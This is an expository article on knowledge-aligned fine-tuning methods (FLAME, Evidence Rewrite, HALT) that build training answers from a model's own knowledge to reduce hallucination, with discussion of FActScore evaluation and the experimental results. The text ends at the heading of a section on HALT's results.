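# Building fine-tuning demonstrations from a model's own knowledge to avoid hallucination

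## Why human-written answers can teach a model to invent facts

Knowledge-aligned supervised fine-tuning is a family of methods for training a language model on example answers whose facts the model already holds. The methods aim to reduce hallucination, which here means generating claims that contradict real-world facts. They are based on a suspicion, which researchers have voiced since at least 2021, that some of a chatbot's hallucinations may come from the examples people write to teach it how to answer well, even when those examples are accurate.

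Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and it picks up many facts in the process. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, is not yet much use in conversation because it may follow a question with another question. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect demonstrations, each an instruction paired with an answer, and train the model to make every token of the answer more probable. In the main experiments ahead, the demonstrations come from Open Assistant (OASST1), a crowd-written set of conversations from which researchers use about 3,200 to 3,500 English opening turns.

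Suppose one instruction asks for a short life of Marta Hollenbeck, a 1920s chemist invented for this example, whom almost no web page mentions. The person writing the answer goes to a library and correctly reports that she was born in Graz in 1893, took her doctorate in Vienna and patented a way of purifying lanolin in 1927. The pretrained model has learned nothing about her, but training still raises the probability of "1893". The model can fit this example by memorising the facts about Hollenbeck, which is slow, or by learning a much easier pattern, which is to answer questions about obscure chemists with a town, a year and a patent in a confident tone. It will then apply that pattern to every other obscure chemist and make up the details.

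Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They reasoned that a model that cannot answer each unfamiliar training question correctly can still lower its total error by learning one "blind guess" that fits all of them on average. They first used multiple-choice questions, with target answers split evenly among A, B, C and D for familiar training questions, and between B and C for unfamiliar ones. After training, the less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to 50% B and 50% C. They then trained the model on trivia questions, using "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar ones, and it increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. This pattern did not appear when they used the same number of "I don't know" answers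 without tying them to unfamiliar questions.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports a different kind of damage. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short factual questions with no documents to consult. They counted a fact as unknown if the pretrained model never produced it when sampled repeatedly with ten differently worded prompts. When they trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on separate test questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% once the model had fitted all its training examples. Much of that loss was on facts the model had known securely. Accuracy on test questions that the pretrained model had answered correctly under every prompt fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period.

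Gekhman and colleagues found that the model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown examples from the training data had almost no effect on accuracy, so on this evidence a developer who stops early avoids most of the harm. The researchers add that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, because the best stopping point differs between tasks. Their experiment covers a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, two open model families. Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by about 15 percentage points as it was trained on new facts, and stayed level when the training data left the new facts out. They attribute the drop mainly to interference between new facts and stored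 ones.

The model guesses badly about facts it never knew, and it also loses facts it knew before. These two separate harms may well have different causes, but both are reasons to keep unknown facts out of the demonstrations.

Neither experiment shows how to do that for ordinary instruction data. A trivia answer is a single fact that the model either knows or doesn't, but the average human answer in OASST1 contains 18.5 separate claims, according to *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), which also tests the effect on such answers directly by varying the share of known claims. A long answer usually mixes known and unknown claims, so discarding it over one unfamiliar date would waste a lot of good training material.

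### Stating the goal

Becker and colleagues therefore define the problem in terms of individual claims. Let K(M) be the set of claims that a pretrained model M already holds. A dataset D is a collection of pairs (P, R), where P is a prompt and R is the human answer to it. C(R|P) is the set of atomic claims in the answer, meaning single statements that can be checked separately. A claim counts only if it is factual, procedural or structural, and only if the prompt does not already supply it. The second condition excludes most claims in a summary of a pasted article. The first includes knowledge that the answer relies on but never states, such as the three-line form of a haiku.

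A demonstration is knowledge-aligned if all its claims are known, that is, if C(R|P) ⊆ K(M). The goal is to turn D into a new dataset D\*, with answers R\*, such that

C(R\*|P) ⊆ K(M) for every pair (P, R\*) in D\*.

Knowledge-aligned SFT is any procedure that builds such a D\* and fine-tunes M on it. Hollenbeck's biography fails the condition because her birthplace, doctorate and patent are all outside K(M).

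Nobody can read K(M) off a model's weights, so each method needs its own test for whether the model knows a claim. Treating knowledge as yes-or-no is also a simplification, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may recall a fact under one wording of a question and miss it under another. Gekhman and colleagues got 40.5% test accuracy from training only on facts that the model recalled under every prompt, and 43.6% from facts that it recalled under some prompts but not others, so a developer who keeps only the facts the model recalls most reliably may be discarding the most useful examples.

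### Known is not the same as true

The condition above does not depend on whether a claim is true. When Becker and colleagues questioned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, they found some true claims missing from the model's knowledge and some false ones included in it.

One human-written answer in OASST1 correctly gives dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. When asked ten times, the model answered 27% every time, which is roughly dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. Although the 85% claim is true, a demonstration containing it trains the model to assert something outside its knowledge.

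The opposite mismatch occurs when a user quotes a line of lyrics and asks for the song. The human answer correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the model named "Beautiful Day" by U2 in all ten of its answers. In the sense used here, the model "knows" that the line is from "Beautiful Day" because it makes that claim consistently, even though the claim is wrong. A demonstration crediting U2 would therefore satisfy C(R|P) ⊆ K(M) while teaching a falsehood.

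It therefore helps to use a separate word, "supported", for claims that outside evidence confirms. Checking a claim against Wikipedia establishes whether it is supported, and asking the model repeatedly establishes whether the model knows it, but neither check establishes both.

### Two routes and a shared procedure

One way to get answers within K(M) is to let the pretrained model write them. The developer shows it a few worked examples, samples an answer R̂, and uses R̂ in place of the human answer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this because human answers may present information that is new to the model. The method assumes that the model knows whatever it writes, which is doubtful. The model may be guessing when it writes R̂, in which case the guesses become training targets. Even the claims it does hold may be false, as with the U2 song. Replacing the human answer also loses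 any facts in it that the model knew but didn't mention in R̂.

The other way is to start from the human answer, estimate whether each claim is in K(M), and cut the claims that aren't. The remaining claims are usually both true and known to the model, provided the human writer was right and the estimates are good. A test that is too lenient keeps claims the model doesn't know, such as Hollenbeck's patent, while one that is too strict removes facts the model could have stated safely.

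Becker and colleagues show that both routes fit one procedure:

1. Decide which prompts to process. Some methods leave a demonstration untouched if its instruction is not fact-seeking, so a request for a history of coffee goes through and a request for a story about a pig on the moon keeps its human answer.
2. Choose the source answer, either the human one or one sampled from the pretrained model.
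3. Split the source answer into atomic claims.
4. Flag the claims that the method's test classifies as unknown, and drop them.
5. Have a second language model rewrite what is left as a fluent answer, or as a refusal if too little is left to answer the prompt.

The simplest methods stop after the second step and train on the whole source answer. The others differ mostly in the second and fourth steps.

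Suppose the human-written biography of Hollenbeck also explains that lanolin is a wax from sheep's wool. This fact is part of the model's knowledge, so step 4 keeps it and removes the birthplace, doctorate and patent. The lanolin fact does not identify Hollenbeck, so the new demonstration is a refusal. For a somewhat better-known chemist, it would be a shorter biography that might keep the field and nationality but omit the dates. By Kang's account of blind guessing, both demonstrations are better training examples than the originals because they pair unfamiliar names with short answers or refusals.

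### Measuring the facts in a long answer

To see whether any of this works, researchers need to grade answers that are partly right. The usual tool comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They observed that a sentence from ChatGPT carried 4.4 pieces of information on average and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so marking whole sentences right or wrong loses too much. FActScore works in three stages. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, a search step retrieves passages relevant to each claim, and another language model decides whether the passages support it. For an answer y with a set of claims A(y),

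f(y) = (number of supported claims in A(y)) / (number of claims in A(y)),

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The formula gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong birth year costs as much as a wrong profession.

Each stage can go wrong. When a splitter designed for biographies is applied to general instructions, it produces claims such as "He has appeared in numerous films", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. In the original human marking, a detail could count as unsupported if Wikipedia should have mentioned it but didn't. Becker and colleagues use a verifier with a third label, for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, and leave those claims out of the score, so an invented detail can go unpenalized if the retrieved pages don't mention it. Still, the best automatic version that Min and colleagues built estimated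 a model's overall score to within two percentage points of human markers.

Two test sets recur in this literature. The first, Biography, prompts a model for "a bio" of a named person and checks the answer against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues built one set of 183 people for human marking and another of 500 for automatic scoring. Like the Hollenbeck case, the test is hard because it includes rarely mentioned people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% on the most widely mentioned people to 16% on the rarest. The second, *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), covers nearly 8,000 people, places, products and other named things extracted from real conversations with chatbots. About 52% have no Wikipedia page, so the evidence comes from web search. Becker and colleagues test on 500 entries from each set.

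The papers score refusals differently. Min and colleagues leave them out of the average, while Becker and colleagues count a refusal as a fully supported answer. Zhao and colleagues report both a lenient score, which leaves refusals out, and a strict score, which is 1 if all the claims in an answer are correct and 0 otherwise, including for refusals. The choice can change how models rank. Claude 3 Haiku came first of fifteen models on the lenient score, with 93.4%, although it answered only 73% of the prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led on the strict score.

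A made-up example shows how much the rules can differ. A model writes ten claims about each of three people. Evidence supports all ten claims about a famous physicist, six about a minor politician, and two about an obscure chemist. Now suppose the model refuses one of the three prompts and gives the same answers to the other two.

| | Answers all three | Refuses the chemist | Refuses the physicist |
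|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 18 of 30 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| FActScore, refusals left out | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| FActScore, refusals count as fully supported | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Strict score | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Refusing to answer about the chemist greatly raises both versions of FActScore, though the model gets no more facts right. It drops eight unsupported claims and two supported ones, which most users would probably consider a fair trade. Refusing to answer about the physicist is clearly a loss, but the score stays at 0.60 if refusals count as fully supported. Under that rule, a refusal can never lower the score, and a model that refused every prompt would score a perfect 1.00. Becker and colleagues therefore report three more numbers with the score: how many prompts the model refused, what share of the claims in its remaining answers are supported by evidence,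 and how many supported claims those answers contain, which is the model's coverage.

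## Training on the pretrained model's own answers to factual questions

FLAME replaces the human answers to fact-seeking instructions with the pretrained model's own answers and trains on them without checking them. This fine-tuning stage is the simplest of the knowledge-aligned methods, and it works without FLAME's later stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Lin and colleagues got the idea from a pilot experiment on biographies, in which more accurate training data produced a less accurate model.

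### The biography pilot

Lin and colleagues chose biographies because accuracy is almost the only thing that matters in one, and because Wikipedia covers public figures well enough to check the claims. They started with 500 people of varied nationality, profession and fame. Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta had already tuned for conversation, wrote biographies of five of them to serve as examples. With those five in its prompt, the much smaller pretrained Llama 2 7B wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495 people, which made 4,950 demonstrations. They built a second set in the same way, but also gave the model ten retrieved Wikipedia passages for each biography. They then fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained model on each set and tested both copies on the 183 people from Min and colleagues' human-marked set.

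| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five examples | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with five examples and retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own unassisted biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The retrieved passages raised the pretrained model's score by 16.3 points, but the copy trained on the resulting biographies scored 2.2 points lower than the copy trained on biographies written without retrieval. Lin and colleagues think this is because the passages contained facts that the pretrained model didn't hold. The training examples leave out the passages, so the copy is trained to produce those facts given only a name. Consistent with this, both copies make about 13.5 supported claims per biography,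 but the copy trained on retrieval-assisted text makes about two more unsupported ones.

A 2.2-point gap on a test of 183 people with a single 7B model is too small to show that accurate outside text does harm in general. The results better support a weaker claim, that a 16-point advantage in the training data did not help the trained model. The copy trained on its own biographies didn't improve either, scoring 37.9, slightly below the untuned model's 39.1 with five examples in its prompt.

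That is roughly what one should expect from the training objective. Write S for the examples in the prompt, p_M for the distribution that the pretrained model's answers come from, and p_θ for the model in training, which sees the prompt P without the examples. For a given prompt, fine-tuning on sampled answers R̂ minimises

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(R̂ | P)] = H(p_M(· | S, P)) + KL(p_M(· | S, P) ‖ p_θ(· | P)).

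The term H measures how varied the pretrained model's answers are, and training can't change it. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. It falls to zero only when the fine-tuned model, without examples, gives every answer the same probability that the pretrained model gave it with examples. A perfect fit therefore reproduces the pretrained model's errors too, because the formula doesn't favour a true answer over a false one that the pretrained model writes just as often. Training on a model's own answers can teach it to answer without examples while roughly preserving its accuracy, but there is little reason to expect it to become more accurate.

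### From biographies to ordinary instructions

Every biography prompt is fact-seeking, but most instructions in OASST1 are not. Human answers are a good source of style and structure for the instructions that aren't fact-seeking, so Lin and colleagues first separate the two kinds.

They took 3,200 opening instructions, each paired with its top-ranked human answer in the dataset, and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on them in the ordinary way. This model is the baseline for everything that follows. They also asked it whether a good reply to each instruction needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It answered yes for 1,013 instructions and no for the other 2,187.

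The sorting is rough. It classified a request to solve a cubic equation by Cardano's method as fact-seeking, though most of the work is algebra. It missed a user's question about what went into creating the assistant, perhaps because the sorting prompt mentions Wikipedia, which is unlikely to have the answer. When the sorting misses a fact-seeking question, the human answer stays in the training data, along with any facts in it that the model didn't learn in pretraining.

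The pretrained model then has to write answers to the 1,013 fact-seeking instructions. It can't do this reliably from the instruction alone, because it may continue "Please give me a brief history of coffee" with another request. If the prompt shows several instructions with their answers before the request about coffee, the most natural continuation is an answer. This technique, called few-shot prompting, changes what the model writes without changing its weights.

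For each fact-seeking instruction, Lin and colleagues use a search model to find the five most similar instructions in the same dataset and put them in the prompt with their human answers. In their illustration, the instruction is about coffee, and the examples include requests for an outline of Turkish history and a brief history of Duke University basketball. The pretrained model then writes ten answers. One opens with coffee's supposed origin in Ethiopia, and another is a timeline that mentions its arrival in Europe in the 16th century. The 1,013 fact-seeking instructions yield 10,130 answers, which replace the human ones. The other 2,187 instructions keep their human answers, and fine-tuning proceeds as usual. Both this model and the baseline also train on 1,630 examples of grading answers, which the later preference stage needs.

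The method needs no fact-checker and no stronger model to write or correct anything. Fine-tuning the 70B model took only about an hour on 64 A100 GPUs. But the examples take up space in the prompt, because human answers can be long. When Becker and colleagues reimplemented the method, they dropped the least relevant examples until the rest filled no more than three quarters of the model's context, and discarded any instruction left with fewer than three examples.

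The examples also influence how much detail the model gives, so replacing a human answer with the model's own doesn't remove all human influence on the level of detail. For instance, the human answer about Duke basketball opens by dating the programme to 1905. A model given this example may well put a date in its first sentence about coffee, whether or not it has a reliable one.

### Results on the larger model

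Lin and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B: one trained only on human answers, one only on the model's own answers, and one on FLAME's mixture of the two. For comparison, they also tested the untuned model on biographies, with five example biographies in its prompt.

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness with Alpaca Eval, a set of 805 varied instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two models' answers. The win rates below are against the model trained on human answers, so that model scores 50.0 by definition. They measured accuracy on the 183 biographies, the 241 Alpaca Eval instructions that the sorting model classed as fact-seeking ("Alpaca Fact"), and FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy instructions from several sources. Each accuracy cell gives the FActScore, followed by the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer. They left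 out the original FActScore's penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims because they expected Alpaca Eval to penalise answers with too little detail.

| Llama 2 70B | Pretrained, with five examples | Human answers only | Own answers only | FLAME's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | – | 50.0 | 48.1 | 51.2 |
| Biography | 53.1 (15.3 / 13.5) | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 48.5 (19.6 / 20.6) | 49.5 (19.9 / 19.5) |
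| Alpaca Fact | – | 38.6 (16.7 / 29.0) | 42.0 (17.5 / 28.4) | 41.4 (18.3 / 27.7) |
| FAVA | – | 54.4 (21.2 / 25.8) | 53.3 (18.3 / 24.2) | 54.2 (19.3 / 22.4) |

The model trained on the mixture scored 4.8 points higher on biographies than the model trained on human answers alone. Its biographies contained, on average, 7.3 fewer unsupported claims and only 1.2 fewer supported ones.

The gain on Alpaca Fact is smaller, at 2.8 points, but it is more convincing in one respect, because it can't come from making fewer claims. The two models make almost the same number of claims per answer, 45.7 for the model trained on human answers and 46.0 for the one trained on the mixture, and the mixture model makes more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. However, the measurement is less well established. Lin and colleagues caution that nobody has carefully studied whether FActScore is valid outside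 biographies, and their checker measures agreement with Wikipedia even when a question is open to debate.

There is no such gain on FAVA. The model trained on human answers scores highest of the three, but only 0.2 points above the mixture. The mixture model makes 3.4 fewer unsupported claims per answer than the baseline and 1.9 fewer supported ones, so its answers are shorter, but its average score is no better. FAVA draws partly on Open Assistant, so unfamiliar kinds of instruction probably don't fully explain the lack of improvement.

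The win rates are too close to tell apart. If two models were equally good, chance alone would typically move the win rate over 805 comparisons by about 1.8 points, so both 48.1% and 51.2% are compatible with no difference from the baseline. Lin and colleagues describe the version trained only on its own answers as slightly worse at following instructions. This is plausible, since human answers presumably show a model how to structure a story or disagree politely with a blog post, but a win rate of 48.1% isn't enough to establish it. There is also no sign that the mixture made the model less helpful.

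### How much of the loss comes back

On biographies, the pretrained model scored 53.1 when given examples, and ordinary SFT lowered this to 44.7, a loss of 8.4 points. FLAME's mixture recovered 4.8 of those points, or about 57%, while training on the model's own answers alone recovered 3.8, or about 45%.

These percentages assume that unknown facts caused the whole 8.4-point drop, and there is good reason to doubt this. The pretrained model, prompted with its five example biographies, makes 28.8 claims per biography, of which 15.3 are supported. The model trained on human answers makes 47.9, of which 21.1 are supported, so its coverage improved. Its score fell because it also made 13.3 more unsupported claims.

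Ordinary SFT may have reduced accuracy partly by teaching the model to write longer answers, which could have happened even if every fact in the human answers had been familiar to the model. A longer biography has to include less well-known facts about a person, so the pretrained model might have scored just as badly if its examples had been two thirds longer. Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

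The comparison is also uneven because the pretrained model's prompt contained five biographies in much the same format, while the fine-tuned models had to learn how to write one from a general mixture of instructions. FLAME's training answers came from prompts with five examples from OASST1, not biographies. Its natural upper limit is the pretrained model's accuracy under those prompts, which may be well below 53.1. If so, the method did better than 57% suggests.

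Differences in length make the gain, like the loss, harder to interpret. The mixture model's biographies contain 39.4 claims, 10.6 more than the pretrained model's, and the number of supported claims rises by 4.6, or 43% of the increase. For the model trained on human answers, the number of supported claims rises by 5.8 out of 19.1, or 30%. FLAME's higher percentage could come from better selection of claims or only from shorter biographies. If each further claim about a person is less likely to be right than the one before, a model that stops earlier would also have a higher percentage.

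The small pilot is less exposed to this problem because all four of its rows average between 34.5 and 37.2 claims, but its gap is only 2.2 points.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports an independent test that controls for length directly. In early runs, the length of a model's answers affected its measured accuracy, so the researchers trimmed the training texts to give each version of an example the same number of claims. They trained 7B versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 either on reference text, such as the opening of a person's Wikipedia page, or on text the model itself had written about the same subjects. The table gives the percentage of claims in the trained model's answers that the reference documents supported.

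| Test subject | Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Reference text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Biographies | Model's own text | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Book and film plots | Reference text | 34.4 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
| Book and film plots | Model's own text | 52.1 | 34.5 | 50.5 |
| Medical terms | Reference text | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Medical terms | Model's own text | 41.1 | 47.9 | 41.2 |

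Training on the model's own text gave better results than training on the reference text in six of the nine comparisons, even though the reference text was more accurate. The clearest case is Llama 2 on biographies. Its answers averaged 15.5 claims after either kind of training, but it scored 9.3 points higher after training on its own text. A difference in length can't explain that gap, so this result supports Lin and colleagues' explanation better than their own recovery figure does.

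Some of the other comparisons are less clear. On plots, Mistral refused 66.5% of prompts after training on its own text and 29.5% after training on reference text, so its higher score may partly reflect which titles it described. On medical terms, training on reference text worked better for two of the three models, by 15.7 points for Mistral and 7.7 for Llama 2. That test has only 100 terms, but the gaps are large, so a developer working in medicine couldn't assume that self-written answers would help.

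The setup also differs from FLAME's. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so their own text may contain patterns that a pretrained model's text would not. Encyclopedia entries also differ from the answers that Open Assistant volunteers write. In the closest replication, Becker and colleagues applied the same recipe to a newer and much smaller pretrained model and found no gain over ordinary SFT.

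### What sorting the instructions adds

Lin and colleagues also trained a version of the 70B model without sorting. Each instruction had one human answer and ten from the pretrained model, and each time an instruction came up in training, the answer was equally likely to come from either source. Its win rate was 47.6, compared with 51.2 with sorting, and its biography score was 48.4, compared with 49.5.

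Lin and colleagues conclude that sorting matters for both helpfulness and accuracy. The helpfulness claim is plausible, because there is no factual reason to prefer a pretrained model's story about a pig on the moon to a person's. However, with only 805 instructions, the 3.6-point difference between the two win rates could be due to chance.

The accuracy result is harder to fit into the theory. Without sorting, about half the training on fact-seeking instructions used human answers, which put back many of the unfamiliar facts that FLAME removes. If those facts were the main cause of the lower score, this model should have scored somewhere between 44.7, the score with only human answers, and 48.5, the score with none. It scored 48.4, almost the same as the model trained without human answers.

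One possible reason is that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, as Gekhman and colleagues found, so halving how often each one appears may keep a short training run from fitting many of them. Another is that differences of about a point on 183 biographies are too small to tell us much. The version trained only on its own answers scores one point below the mixture on biographies, although both use the pretrained model's answers for every fact-seeking instruction and differ only on the rest. There is no obvious reason in the theory why human-written stories and opinions would make biographies more accurate, so this difference may well be noise. The gaps of 3.8 to 4.8 points between these two versions and ordinary SFT are less likely to be noise.

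### Inventions and false beliefs in the training answers

FLAME assumes that the pretrained model knows everything it writes, and that everything it knows is suitable for fine-tuning demonstrations. Becker and colleagues point out that either assumption can be wrong.

A model may invent facts as it writes. Suppose its prompt contains five biographies followed by the name of Marta Hollenbeck, the fictional chemist from earlier. Every example gives a birthplace, so the model writes "she was born in" and must then name a town. If it has no information about her, it may assign modest probabilities to Vienna, Graz, Prague and a dozen other towns. Sampling picks one, and the rest of the biography then has to agree with it. A second sample may well pick a different town. FLAME keeps everything it samples, so it would train on both answers, even though neither town is in K(M) in any useful sense.

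In the pilot, Llama 2 7B made 22.0 unsupported claims per biography of a test person when given examples but no passages. Lin and colleagues chose the people for training and testing in the same way, so the 4,950 training biographies probably contained about 109,000 unsupported claims. Some of these would be stable false beliefs, and others may be true details that Wikipedia doesn't mention, but a large share of those about obscure people must be guesses.

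Training on so many errors did surprisingly little harm, with a drop from 39.1 to 37.9. The model was already inclined to make these errors, so the training objective requires little change to its weights. Training on a human answer about Hollenbeck would instead push it towards a specific year that it had no reason to favour. But training on the model's own answers does nothing to discourage guessing. FLAME's examples pair unfamiliar names with full, confident biographies, and by Kang and colleagues' account the model will repeat that pattern for other unfamiliar names.

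The other assumption fails when the model's knowledge is wrong, as with the lyrics it wrongly credited to U2. If that question were in FLAME's training data, the method would replace a correct human answer with ten that repeat the mistake.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions, is a partial check on this. The mixture model scored about a point lower than the ordinary SFT model on each of three multiple-choice measures, for example 44.8 against 45.7. Lin and colleagues consider these differences insignificant and note that choosing from a list is unlike writing a long answer. When the models wrote out their answers, the mixture model scored higher on two measures based on word overlap with reference answers. The multiple-choice results give no sign that FLAME corrects misconceptions, though none of the results show that it makes them worse.

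The two problems need different remedies. An invented birthplace tends to change from one sample to the next, so comparing the ten answers FLAME already collects would be a good way to spot guesses, but the method doesn't do this. Comparison would not catch the U2 error, because all ten answers agree on it. Catching that error requires evidence from outside the model.

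## Checking the model's own answers before training on them

The obvious repair for FLAME is to check each self-written answer against outside evidence and delete whatever fails. If T is the set of true claims, the new answer R\* to a prompt P should contain only

C(R̂|P) ∩ T,

the claims that the model wrote in its own answer R̂ and that are also true.

This differs from training on correct answers. When the pretrained model credits the "Dear Prudence" lyric to U2, a fact-check rejects the claim and the method trains on a refusal. The evidence may well name the right title, but the method doesn't put it in the training answer because the model never produced it.

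A true claim in the model's own answer is evidence, though not proof, that the model knows it. A model guessing among a dozen towns will occasionally pick Graz, and the check will keep that answer. But guesses are usually wrong, so the check removes most of them. Suppose the model recalls half the claims in a batch and guesses the other half, and that 90% of the recalled claims and 10% of the guesses are true. Out of every hundred claims, the check keeps 45 recalled ones and 5 guesses, so the share of guesses falls from a half to a tenth.

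### Evidence Rewrite

Becker and colleagues added such a check to FLAME's recipe and named the result Evidence Rewrite. As in FLAME, only fact-seeking instructions get new answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, does the splitting, judging and rewriting:

1. The pretrained model writes an answer to the instruction.
2. A second prompt shows the model that answer and asks for one twice as long, which should use everything in the first and add new facts.
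3. GPT-4o mini splits the longer answer into atomic claims.
4. For each claim, a search finds the five most relevant Wikipedia pages, cuts them into passages and picks the five passages that best match the claim.
5. GPT-4o mini reads the claim alongside the five passages and labels it supported or not supported.
6. GPT-4o mini receives the instruction and the list of supported claims, and composes an answer from them without adding anything. If too little is left, it tells the user that it doesn't know.

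If the model makes up a full life of Hollenbeck, no passage will support it, and the training answer becomes a refusal.

The fifth step has only two labels, so the method also deletes claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. This seems sensible, since training on invented claims teaches the model to make things up, and deleting a true claim only shortens a training answer.

The procedure probably loses some useful material that isn't false. GPT-4o mini is prompted to skip opinions, advice and instructions when it splits an answer into claims, and the rewriting prompt doesn't include the original answer. An answer about a sprained ankle could therefore lose its practical steps even if the anatomy is kept.

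The second step, which Becker and colleagues call brainstorming, expands the answer before the fact-check, because a fact-check can only remove claims. If a model writes ten claims and evidence supports four, the new answer has four claims, and a model trained on many such answers learns to write short ones. If the model first expands the answer to twenty claims, of which seven are supported, the training answer is nearly twice as long and still contains nothing false. The expansion also draws out facts the model knew but hadn't mentioned. When Becker and colleagues left this step out, the trained model made 19% fewer supported claims on WildHallucinations and 33% fewer on Biography, and was no more accurate.

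Asking a model for new facts also encourages it to guess, so the method depends more on the check. Some of the extra length may be padding. One of the two worked examples in the expansion prompt is a biography of the Indian film director Lokesh Kanagaraj, and its longer version mostly adds praise for his films and his "distinctive visual style" rather than dates and places.

### HALT and the treatment of reasoning errors

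Evidence Rewrite relies on being able to delete a wrong claim without affecting the others, which isn't possible in a proof or a computer program. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2025) handle both cases. Their method needs no search step because every training prompt comes with a reference to check against.

The pretrained model answers each prompt after being given four randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset with their reference answers. Its answer is split into fragments, which are atomic claims in a biography and lines or steps in a mathematics solution. Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, then checks each fragment against the reference, which is the person's whole Wikipedia article for a biography and the worked solution for a mathematics problem.

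The fragments of a biography are independent, so HALT deletes the wrong ones. In the paper's example, a user asks about Barack Obama's dog, and the model writes that Obama, the 45th president, had a deceased German Shepherd called Sunny. This answer splits into four claims, about the presidency, the dog's name, its death and its breed. Only the name passes, so the training answer is that Obama had a dog called Sunny. If no claim had passed, the training answer would have been "Unsure from here".

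In mathematics and code, each step builds on the ones before it, so HALT keeps everything before the first error and replaces the rest with "Unsure from here". In the researchers' example, the model is asked to solve 4x² + 3x − 7 = 0. It correctly compares the equation with the form ax² + bx + c = 0, but then misremembers the quadratic formula, writing 2ac instead of 4ac, and gets x = 3 and x = −10 instead of 1 and −7/4. The training answer keeps only the first step, followed by "Unsure from here". Franzmeyer and colleagues treat answers to medical questions the same way, as chains of reasoning.

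HALT has no rewriting step, so its training biographies are lists of facts, one per line. The training prompts also instruct the model to list only facts it is certain about and to write "Unsure from here" if it doesn't know how to continue. A model trained this way learns to be cautious when the prompt requests it, and may be less careful when a user asks for a biography without requesting caution.

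### Setting how cautious the model becomes

A single sample gives only a rough idea of what a model can do, so Franzmeyer and colleagues take several and use the spread among them as a dial. They sample N answers to a prompt, score each by the share of its fragments that are correct, and sort them from worst to best. They then build the training answer from number

n\* = ⌈αN⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With five samples, α = 0.4 selects the second-worst answer, 0.6 the middle one and 0.8 the second-best. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe choosing among the three most accurate samples, which doesn't fit this formula. Either way, a lower setting means a worse sample.)

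One of their training prompts asks about Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint. At α = 0.4, the training answer contains only the date of his death. At 0.6, it also gives his approximate year of birth and identifies him as a Christian saint, and at 0.8 it adds his feast day in the Eastern Orthodox Church. Another prompt asks what fraction of a rectangle is occupied by a triangle with the same base and height. At 0.4, the answer stops after the triangle's area. At 0.6, it stops after the rectangle's area, and at 0.8 it reaches the correct fraction, one half.

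HALT removes a sample's errors before training, so a worse sample leaves fewer facts to train on. A fact that is correct even in a poor sample is probably one that the model gets right most of the time, which is why training on a worse sample can make the model more reliable.

The simplest case makes this exact. Suppose the whole answer is one claim, and each sample gets it right with probability p, independently of the others. Let k = ⌈αN⌉. The answer in position k is correct only if at least N − k + 1 of the samples are correct, so the claim enters the training data with probability

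Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = N − k + 1 to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. Otherwise the training answer is "Unsure from here". For five samples, the formula gives these probabilities of training on the claim:

| Chance that one sample is right | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.99 | >0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
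| 0.1 | <0.001 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

At the cautious setting, the model mostly learns to assert what it gets right nearly every time and to stop otherwise. This setting also filters out most lucky guesses. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would pass a single check one time in ten, but at α = 0.4 it passes about once in 2,000 prompts. The protection is weaker for long answers, because HALT ranks whole answers and a mediocre answer can contain a lucky guess.

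This adjustment fails at its lowest settings. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that training on the least accurate samples could bring both completeness and correctness close to zero, presumably because so little was left in the training answers to learn from.

### HALT's results in four domains

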